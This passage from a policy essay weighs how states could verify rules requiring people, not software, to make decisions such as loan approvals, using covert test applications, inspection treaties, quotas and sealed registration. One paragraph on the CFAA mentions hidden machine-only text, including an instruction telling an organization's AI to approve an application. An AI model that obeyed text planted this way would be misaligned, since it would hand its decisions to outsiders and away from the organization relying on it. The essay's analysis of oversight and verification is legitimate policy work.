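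The wording of a delegation limit could therefore determine whether testers can sue. If a law only required banks to have people decide on loans, a tester who didn't want a loan might have trouble showing that an automated refusal injured them. If it also forbade banks to lie to any person about who made the decision, a tester who received a false answer would be in much the same position as Coleman. The tester would have to be a real person, since an invented applicant can't sue.

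The government can enforce the law whether or not a tester has standing to sue. The Justice Department set up its own fair-housing testing program in 1991 and can bring cases based on the results.

### Unannounced tobacco inspections

The Synar rules require American states to carry out unannounced inspections each year at a random sample of shops that sell tobacco and are open to young people. Usually, someone below the legal age tries to buy cigarettes and an adult supervisor records the result. A state whose estimated violation rate is above 20% can lose up to 10% of a federal grant for preventing and treating drug and alcohol abuse. The maximum penalty was 40% until 2019.

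States choose the shops at random from a list or from randomly selected areas. A list has to cover at least 80% of the eligible shops. The sample must be large enough that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is no more than 3 percentage points above the estimate. For a simple random sample from a large number of shops, this means

n = 1.645² × p × (1 − p) / 0.03²

where p is the share of shops that sell to the young inspectors. A state with a rate of 20% needs about 481 completed inspections, and one with a rate of 10% needs about 271.

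The national average rate fell from about 40% in 1997 to just under 10% in 2013. Better behavior by shops may not explain the whole drop, because the states run the tests themselves and lose money if the results are bad. A state could lower its rate by sending teenagers who look very young. In 2001, the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that some states had used inaccurate or incomplete lists of shops.

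Countries could use a similar scheme to estimate how common automated decisions are without accusing any particular bank. They would need to correct the results for the test's power. This correction matters less with cigarettes because the inspector sees whether the clerk agrees to sell. If a test detects 80% of the banks that automate decisions and 20% of all banks test positive, the true share is about 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%, assuming almost no false positives.

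### Invented applications to agencies and banks

Sending a made-up application to an American federal agency can be a crime. Under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government normally faces up to five years in prison. The statute has no exception for research. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision. Most useful test applications would meet this definition, because the tester invents an income or a business to get a decision on it. Asking about published rules under a false name is probably safer, since the agency should give everyone the same answer.

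Official testers nevertheless send fictitious applications. In 2014, the GAO invented 12 people and applied by phone and online for subsidized health insurance on their behalf. The federal marketplace approved 11 of them. The GAO has a legal mandate to examine federal programs, whereas a university researcher doing the same would have to rely on prosecutors not to bring charges. The researcher could ask the agency or its inspector general for permission, but would then have to trust them not to warn the staff who handle applications.

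Testing a bank may be riskier still. Section 1014 of the same code covers false statements intended to influence a federally insured bank, including those in loan applications, and the penalty can reach 30 years in prison. In United States v. Wells (1997), the Supreme Court held that the false statement doesn't have to be material. A tester who planned to turn the loan down would still be lying to influence the bank's decision.

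Testers can avoid lying by using real applicants. In Thompson v. United States (2025), the Court ruled that Section 1014 doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. A real small business could describe its finances accurately and apply for a loan it didn't need, as long as it truthfully answered any question about its plans. But the tester could vary the application much less, as with the real companies in the bank-account study.

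### Fictitious accounts on websites

Many applications go through websites whose terms of service forbid false information. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might violate the CFAA.

In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), two computer scientists who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to protect them from prosecution. The court concluded that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the plan wasn't a crime under that law. The ruling helped testers, but a trial court's interpretation doesn't bind other courts.

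The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough. But the Court did not decide whether a contract or written policy can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password. A website could therefore still argue that its terms excluded fictitious users from the start.

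Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough on its own to justify federal charges under the CFAA. The policy doesn't stop a website from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract, and the department can change it.

Neither case involved machine-only text. Another part of the CFAA covers intentionally causing damage by sending information or commands to a computer, and damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or data. A hidden request to use an unusual word would probably not count as damage. An instruction to approve the application is legally riskier, because the organization could say that the tester deliberately corrupted its decision.

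### What the authorized schemes have in common

Official bodies are responsible for the EU's product inspections, the Synar inspections and the GAO's tests, so a company can find out afterwards who tested it and complain if the tester went too far. Private fair-housing groups have more freedom, but those that receive federal testing grants have had to use trained or experienced testers with no financial interest in the result.

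Each scheme also has a limited purpose. A teenager on a Synar inspection checks one kind of sale, and an EU authority looks for breaches of product rules. These limits make it easier to judge whether a test was necessary and harder to use the test as a pretext for collecting trade secrets. A law on delegation limits could similarly allow inspectors to investigate who decides on applications but not how a bank prices its loans.

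Testers need protection from the laws they would otherwise break. States that send teenagers to buy cigarettes generally exempt them from penalties for trying. The European Union's 2026 amendments address the same problem for AI that can generate child abuse material, because checking a system may involve trying to make it produce some. They allow legitimate testing where national law provides a defense. A delegation law would need a similar exemption for false statements in approved test applications, and the exemption should explicitly cover machine-only text.

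The evidence required depends on the consequences of the result. Synar results mainly affect a state's grant, so a statistical estimate is enough. An EU authority that wants to order a company to change its system has to explain its grounds and normally hear the company's side first. The hearing would be especially useful in a test for automation, because a bank, for example, could show that an employee had read the file and used a standard reply.

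None of the schemes requires the organization to consent to each test. A published law gives every organization notice that someone may test it, much as employers tell staff to expect mystery shoppers without revealing which customers they are.

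## What permissions states would have to give one another

A legislature can authorize covert tests only in its own country. To test organizations abroad, a state or an international agency would need the other country's consent, most likely in an annex to the treaty that set the delegation limit.

### No treaty to verify yet

No treaty in force seems to require people, rather than software, to make ordinary decisions such as those on loans or benefits. The closest text is Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), an updated data protection treaty. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless their views are taken into consideration. A bank's software could therefore still decide on a loan if the process took the applicant's views into account. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) reports 34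 ratifications as of June 2026, four fewer than the treaty needs to take effect even partially.

A newer treaty covers AI specifically. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention sets general principles such as oversight and transparency, but doesn't specify which decisions people must make.

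States have gone further on weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that government experts agree humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons systems. But a November 2026 conference in Geneva did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it gave the experts two years to draft a text and left its legal status open. Test requests would be little help in verifying compliance with such a text, because weapons systems don't take requests from the people they target.

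The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement in November 2026, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
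- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement mostly concerns companies that develop AI, and it doesn't reserve any decisions for people. A bank that let software refuse every loan could comply with the first guardrail if somebody could intervene. The details may change, since the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British law, so there may be no domestic model to copy for some time.

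### What researchers have proposed for verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look at agreements covering AI that runs on thousands of high-end chips for months. They propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. In the technical layers, a country declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier checks that the declarations are accurate and leave out no large amount of computing.

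This would not work for a delegation limit. A bank's scoring program may run on one ordinary server, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. Even a perfect record of the server's work would show only that the software recommended a refusal, not whether a loan officer then read the file.

Baker and colleagues come closest to discussing test requests in a footnote about checking public AI products through their websites. They give three reasons why this isn't enough: it misses AI that the public can't access, a dishonest operator might recognize the test and fake the response, and a model's behavior doesn't reveal how it was trained. The first and third reasons matter less for a delegation limit, because an application reaches a ministry's internal software even if the public can't query it directly, and the tester wants to know who decided, not how the model was trained. The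 risk of faked responses still applies in full, although Baker and colleagues think that recognizing tests may be difficult.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to locate AI chips, check that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirm that an evaluation tested the right model. One supporting method, "external deployment monitoring", includes interacting with a country's deployed AI systems to estimate how capable they are. The tester would already know that these systems were AI. Neither study seems to consider sending test requests to an organization to find out whether it uses AI to make decisions.

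Both studies propose whistleblower programs and interviews, which would suit a delegation limit well. Loan officers know whether they read the files, and a large bank would need many of them to keep quiet. But Baker and colleagues warn that automation could leave fewer people able to report a violation. A ministry that replaced 200 officers with two would have only two potential whistleblowers. Test requests don't depend on the number of staff, so they would be most valuable in organizations that have automated the most.

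### Official acts on foreign territory

In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Some countries enforce this principle through their criminal law.

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, if the act is one that only a public authority may perform. It also covers anyone who facilitates such an act, and the penalty is normally up to three years in prison. In November 2021, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Swiss asset manager who had given American prosecutors files on clients. The court held that people may hand over only material they are free to dispose of, and that non-public information identifying third parties must go through official channels.

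A reply to an invented applicant contains no real client's data, so it is less sensitive than the asset manager's files. But a bank employee who gave foreign inspectors the bank's records on real applicants could be in much the same position as the asset manager. A local contractor who sent test applications for a foreign government might also be at risk. The Swiss government can authorize acts that Article 271 would otherwise forbid. But if it had to approve each test, it would learn each target in advance.

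China's 2004 measures on foreign-related investigation restrict information gathering more directly. Article 9 bars overseas organizations and individuals from conducting market or social surveys in China themselves. They have to use a licensed Chinese institution, and social surveys also need official approval. The measures define social surveys to include questionnaires, interviews, observation and other ways of collecting information about society, so a series of test applications could well count as one. If it did, the application for approval would reveal the test to the Chinese authorities.

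It is unclear whether these rules cover an email from abroad. One argument that they do not is that the tester never enters the country, forces nobody to answer and uses a channel that the bank has opened to the public. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international law experts of how the law applies online, supports this view. It treats police who use false pretenses to get into a closed online forum as acting on their own territory, even if the forum is hosted abroad, as long as it is meant to be accessible to users in their country. By the same reasoning, an application to a Swiss bank that accepts foreign customers would be safer than one to a Chinese welfare office that serves only local residents.

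The tester is collecting evidence for a government by lying. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets investigators access stored data abroad with the lawful and voluntary consent of someone entitled to disclose it, and official guidance on the convention says this person must not have been deceived. The rule doesn't apply directly to a bank's answers to an applicant, but it suggests a reply obtained under a false name is a poor substitute for consent.

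Scholars disagree about remote searches too. Jack Goldsmith defended them in *The Internet and the Legitimacy of Remote Cross-Border Searches* (2001), while Ahmed Ghappour warned in *Searching Places Unknown* (2017) that hacking by American police could breach other countries' sovereignty and cause diplomatic conflict. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to download evidence from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but Russia charged one of the agents with hacking. A test request is much less intrusive because nobody breaks into anything. Still, a state that wants to protect its testers can't rely on its own interpretation of the law, so the treaty would have to explicitly allow other members to send test requests.

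### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes one of the strongest inspection rights that states have granted one another. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory to resolve a suspicion of cheating, and the other member can't refuse.

The convention has several safeguards against abuse. Within 12 hours of receiving an inspection request, the executive council of the enforcing organization can block it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention if three-quarters of the council's 41 members agree. The accused country also has a right to "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.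 Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection and can consider making the accuser pay for it.

The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and may then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site, so five days can pass between notice and entry. Chemical traces may survive that long, and inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But a ministry could switch off its software and have people make the decisions within an afternoon, so an organization must not receive any notice of a test for automation.

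No state seems to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but the lack of requests also suggests a flaw in the design. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly, may reveal its intelligence sources, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out many routine inspections of chemical plants every year, because they don't require an accusation. Test requests should therefore also be routine, with an agency choosing most of the targets at random.

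### Covert tests at European airports

The European Commission inspects airports to check whether member states apply the EU's aviation security rules. Under Regulation 300/2008, the airports get no warning of these inspections, but the Commission must inform the member state in good time. The implementing rules, in Regulation 72/2010, normally require it to give the national authority two months' notice.

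These rules allow covert tests. They define a test as a trial of security measures that simulates an intent to commit an unlawful act, such as carrying a weapon through a checkpoint. Inspectors may run one only after notifying the national authority and in close cooperation with it, but the screeners don't know about the test. After an inspection, the state receives a report and has three months to respond with a plan to fix the problems.

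| | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Commission airport inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An accusation by another member | The Commission's own program |
| Notice to the government | At least 12 hours | Normally two months |
| Notice to the site | Through the government | None |
| Covert tests | No | Yes, with the national authority's cooperation |

The airport model works because the Commission and the national authority both want screeners to find weapons. A government with a delegation limit may not want anyone to discover its ministries breaking it, and a ministry that received two months' notice could prepare thoroughly. The government would therefore have to consent to the testing program as a whole without learning the dates of individual tests, much as laboratories accept double-blind doping samples.

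### Clauses for a testing annex

No treaty contains an annex of this kind. The clauses in this table extend the chemical weapons and airport models to test requests:

| Clause | Abuse it prevents | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral agency sends the tests | A rival picks targets to embarrass or spy on a country | The agency has less local knowledge and intelligence |
| Some organizations and decisions are exempt | Tests endanger lives or probe the military | Violators can hide behind an exemption |
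| Each country has an annual quota | A rival floods its offices with fake applications | Most violators go untested in any one year |
| Testers register each test in sealed form | A tester publishes only the results that suit it | Testers can't improvise |
| Registered testers have immunity | A country arrests testers to stop the program | Methods outside the agreed list remain illegal |
| Limits apply to burden and personal data | Tests waste staff time or expose real people | Tests may end before the final decision |
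| No intelligence agency may use the results | Inspection becomes a cover for spying | Evidence of other wrongdoing goes unused |
| The organization may explain a result | An honest bank is punished for a standard reply | A dishonest one has time to invent an excuse |
| A positive result triggers a second test first | One false alarm becomes a diplomatic crisis | Some real violations fail to show up twice |

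Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off between verifiers. They think that states may trust a third party more than a rival, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. For test requests, states could nominate organizations they suspect, and the agency could decide which of these to test and mix them with random targets.

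The agency would also need applicants who can pass an identity check. If the host government issued a set of invented identities, it could secretly give the list to its banks. Real volunteers with their own documents would reduce that risk but would limit which applicant details the agency could vary. The agency might use volunteers for banks and invented applicants for organizations that don't check identity.

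Exemptions would probably cause the most argument. Exempting ambulance dispatchers is reasonable, since a false emergency could delay help for a real patient. But a government could also declare its immigration or police decisions too sensitive to test, even though these may be the decisions that most need a person to make them. The annex should contain a closed list of exemptions and require another form of inspection for each, such as staff interviews or planted cases under managed access. For example, inspectors could observe how an ambulance service handles simulated calls outside its live system.

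#### How much a quota would detect

Suppose a country has 400 banks and accepts 1,200 test requests a year. Detecting a 50-point effect takes about two dozen requests per bank, so the agency can test 50 banks a year. If 10% of all the banks have automated their decisions, the sample should include about five of them, and a test with 80% statistical power should detect about four.

The probability of catching any particular violator is much lower. A violating bank has a 50/400 chance of being tested in a given year and an 80% chance of being detected if tested, so its chance of being caught that year is 10%. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A quota of this size would show whether violations are widespread in a country, but a single bank could cheat for years without being caught.

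The test would also produce false alarms. With a false positive rate of 5% per bank, about two of the 45 honest banks in the sample would test positive, so a third of the accusations would be wrong. If the agency retests every bank that tests positive, and the errors are independent, the expected number of honest banks that fail both tests falls to about 0.1. However, retesting lowers power from 80% to 64%, and the chance of catching a particular violator within five years from 41% to 34%. The agency would also have to reserve about 150 requests for second tests.

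After two positive results, the agency should ask the bank for an explanation before accusing it, because the bank's officers may only have followed a script, as bank staff apparently did in the anonymous-company experiments. To make it harder to invent an excuse, the agency could demand records made at the time and interview the officers separately. If the explanation was unconvincing, the agency could ask to plant test cases in the bank's files. It would report the matter to the treaty's members only if the bank refused or the planted cases confirmed the result. This would be slow, but a treaty body that made false accusations would soon lose its members' consent.

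#### How sealed registration would work

Before sending anything, the testers write down the target, the exact text, the dates and the rule for deciding whether the result is positive. They add a long random string and put the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. They deposit only the fingerprint with a neutral body. After the test, they reveal the file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the deposited one. If the testers had changed a single character, the two would almost certainly not match.

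Registration prevents selective publication. If a hostile tester ran 20 tests with a false positive rate of 5% on honest organizations, it would have a 64% chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.95^20) and could publish only that one. With registration, everyone knows there were 20 tests and can demand the other 19 results. The neutral body can also count the deposits against the quota without knowing the targets, so a leak from its office can't warn them.

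The neutral body can't stop the agency from testing an exempt organization, because it doesn't know the target until the agency opens the file. The annex could penalize such a test afterwards by reducing the agency's quota. Testers would also have to register a new test before following up on an odd reply. For chatbots, where good follow-up questions matter, they could register a set of permitted questions and choose among them during the conversation.

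#### Immunity and limits on the tests

Immunity should cover local people who help send a registered test, as well as the false statements and machine-only text that a domestic law would have to exempt. It should not cover taking money or stealing a password to get into a computer. States would also have to write these protections into their own law, since in many countries a treaty alone doesn't stop a prosecutor from applying the criminal code.

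A limit of half an hour of staff time per request would keep the burden to about 12 hours for each tested bank, or 600 hours a year for all 50. This limit may be too strict for decisions that involve several interviews, so the agency could negotiate a higher one for them and test fewer organizations. Testers would withdraw an application as soon as they had a result and would never accept a loan. The agency should also delete the names of staff who replied, unless it needs them for an interview.

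States could still pass intelligence to the agency, but the agency could not pass results back. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, so a complete separation would cut off too much useful information.

### Espionage, fraud and time to prepare

A critic could reasonably call the scheme licensed espionage, because people working for outsiders would lie to a country's banks and ministries to learn how they operate. According to US press reports in 1999, American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. States that remember this may doubt any promise not to misuse the results.

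But states have agreed to similar activities before. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members let one another fly unarmed reconnaissance planes over their territory. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights on 72 hours' notice. The treaty restricted the cameras and let all members obtain the images. Outside the treaty, many countries would have treated the same flights as spying. Sealed registration and shared results could make test requests similarly acceptable, and the tests would reveal much less than reconnaissance flights do. Such consent can be fragile, however. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia followed in 2021.

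Fraud is a weaker objection if the tester takes nothing and the host country has authorized the deception by law. The program could still harm real applicants, because a bank that knows about it may become suspicious of unusual customers or foreigners and turn some of them away. None of the clauses would fully prevent this.

The critic could add that organizations can infer from a quota how much testing to expect. A ministry that found out in September that the agency had used up the year's quota could automate everything until January without risk of being tested. The annex should therefore treat the quota as a maximum, let the agency choose a smaller number at random, and keep that number secret until the year is over.

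Advance knowledge of the program is a bigger problem when the tests are easy to recognize. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a year, 24 of them tests, and has an employee read the 500 that look most unusual. At half an hour each, this takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. If all the tests are among those 500, the bank can automate the other 9,500 decisions with little risk of detection. If the tests look like ordinary applications, reading 500 files would catch only one or two of the 24, and the bank would have to put people in charge of nearly every decision to avoid detection.
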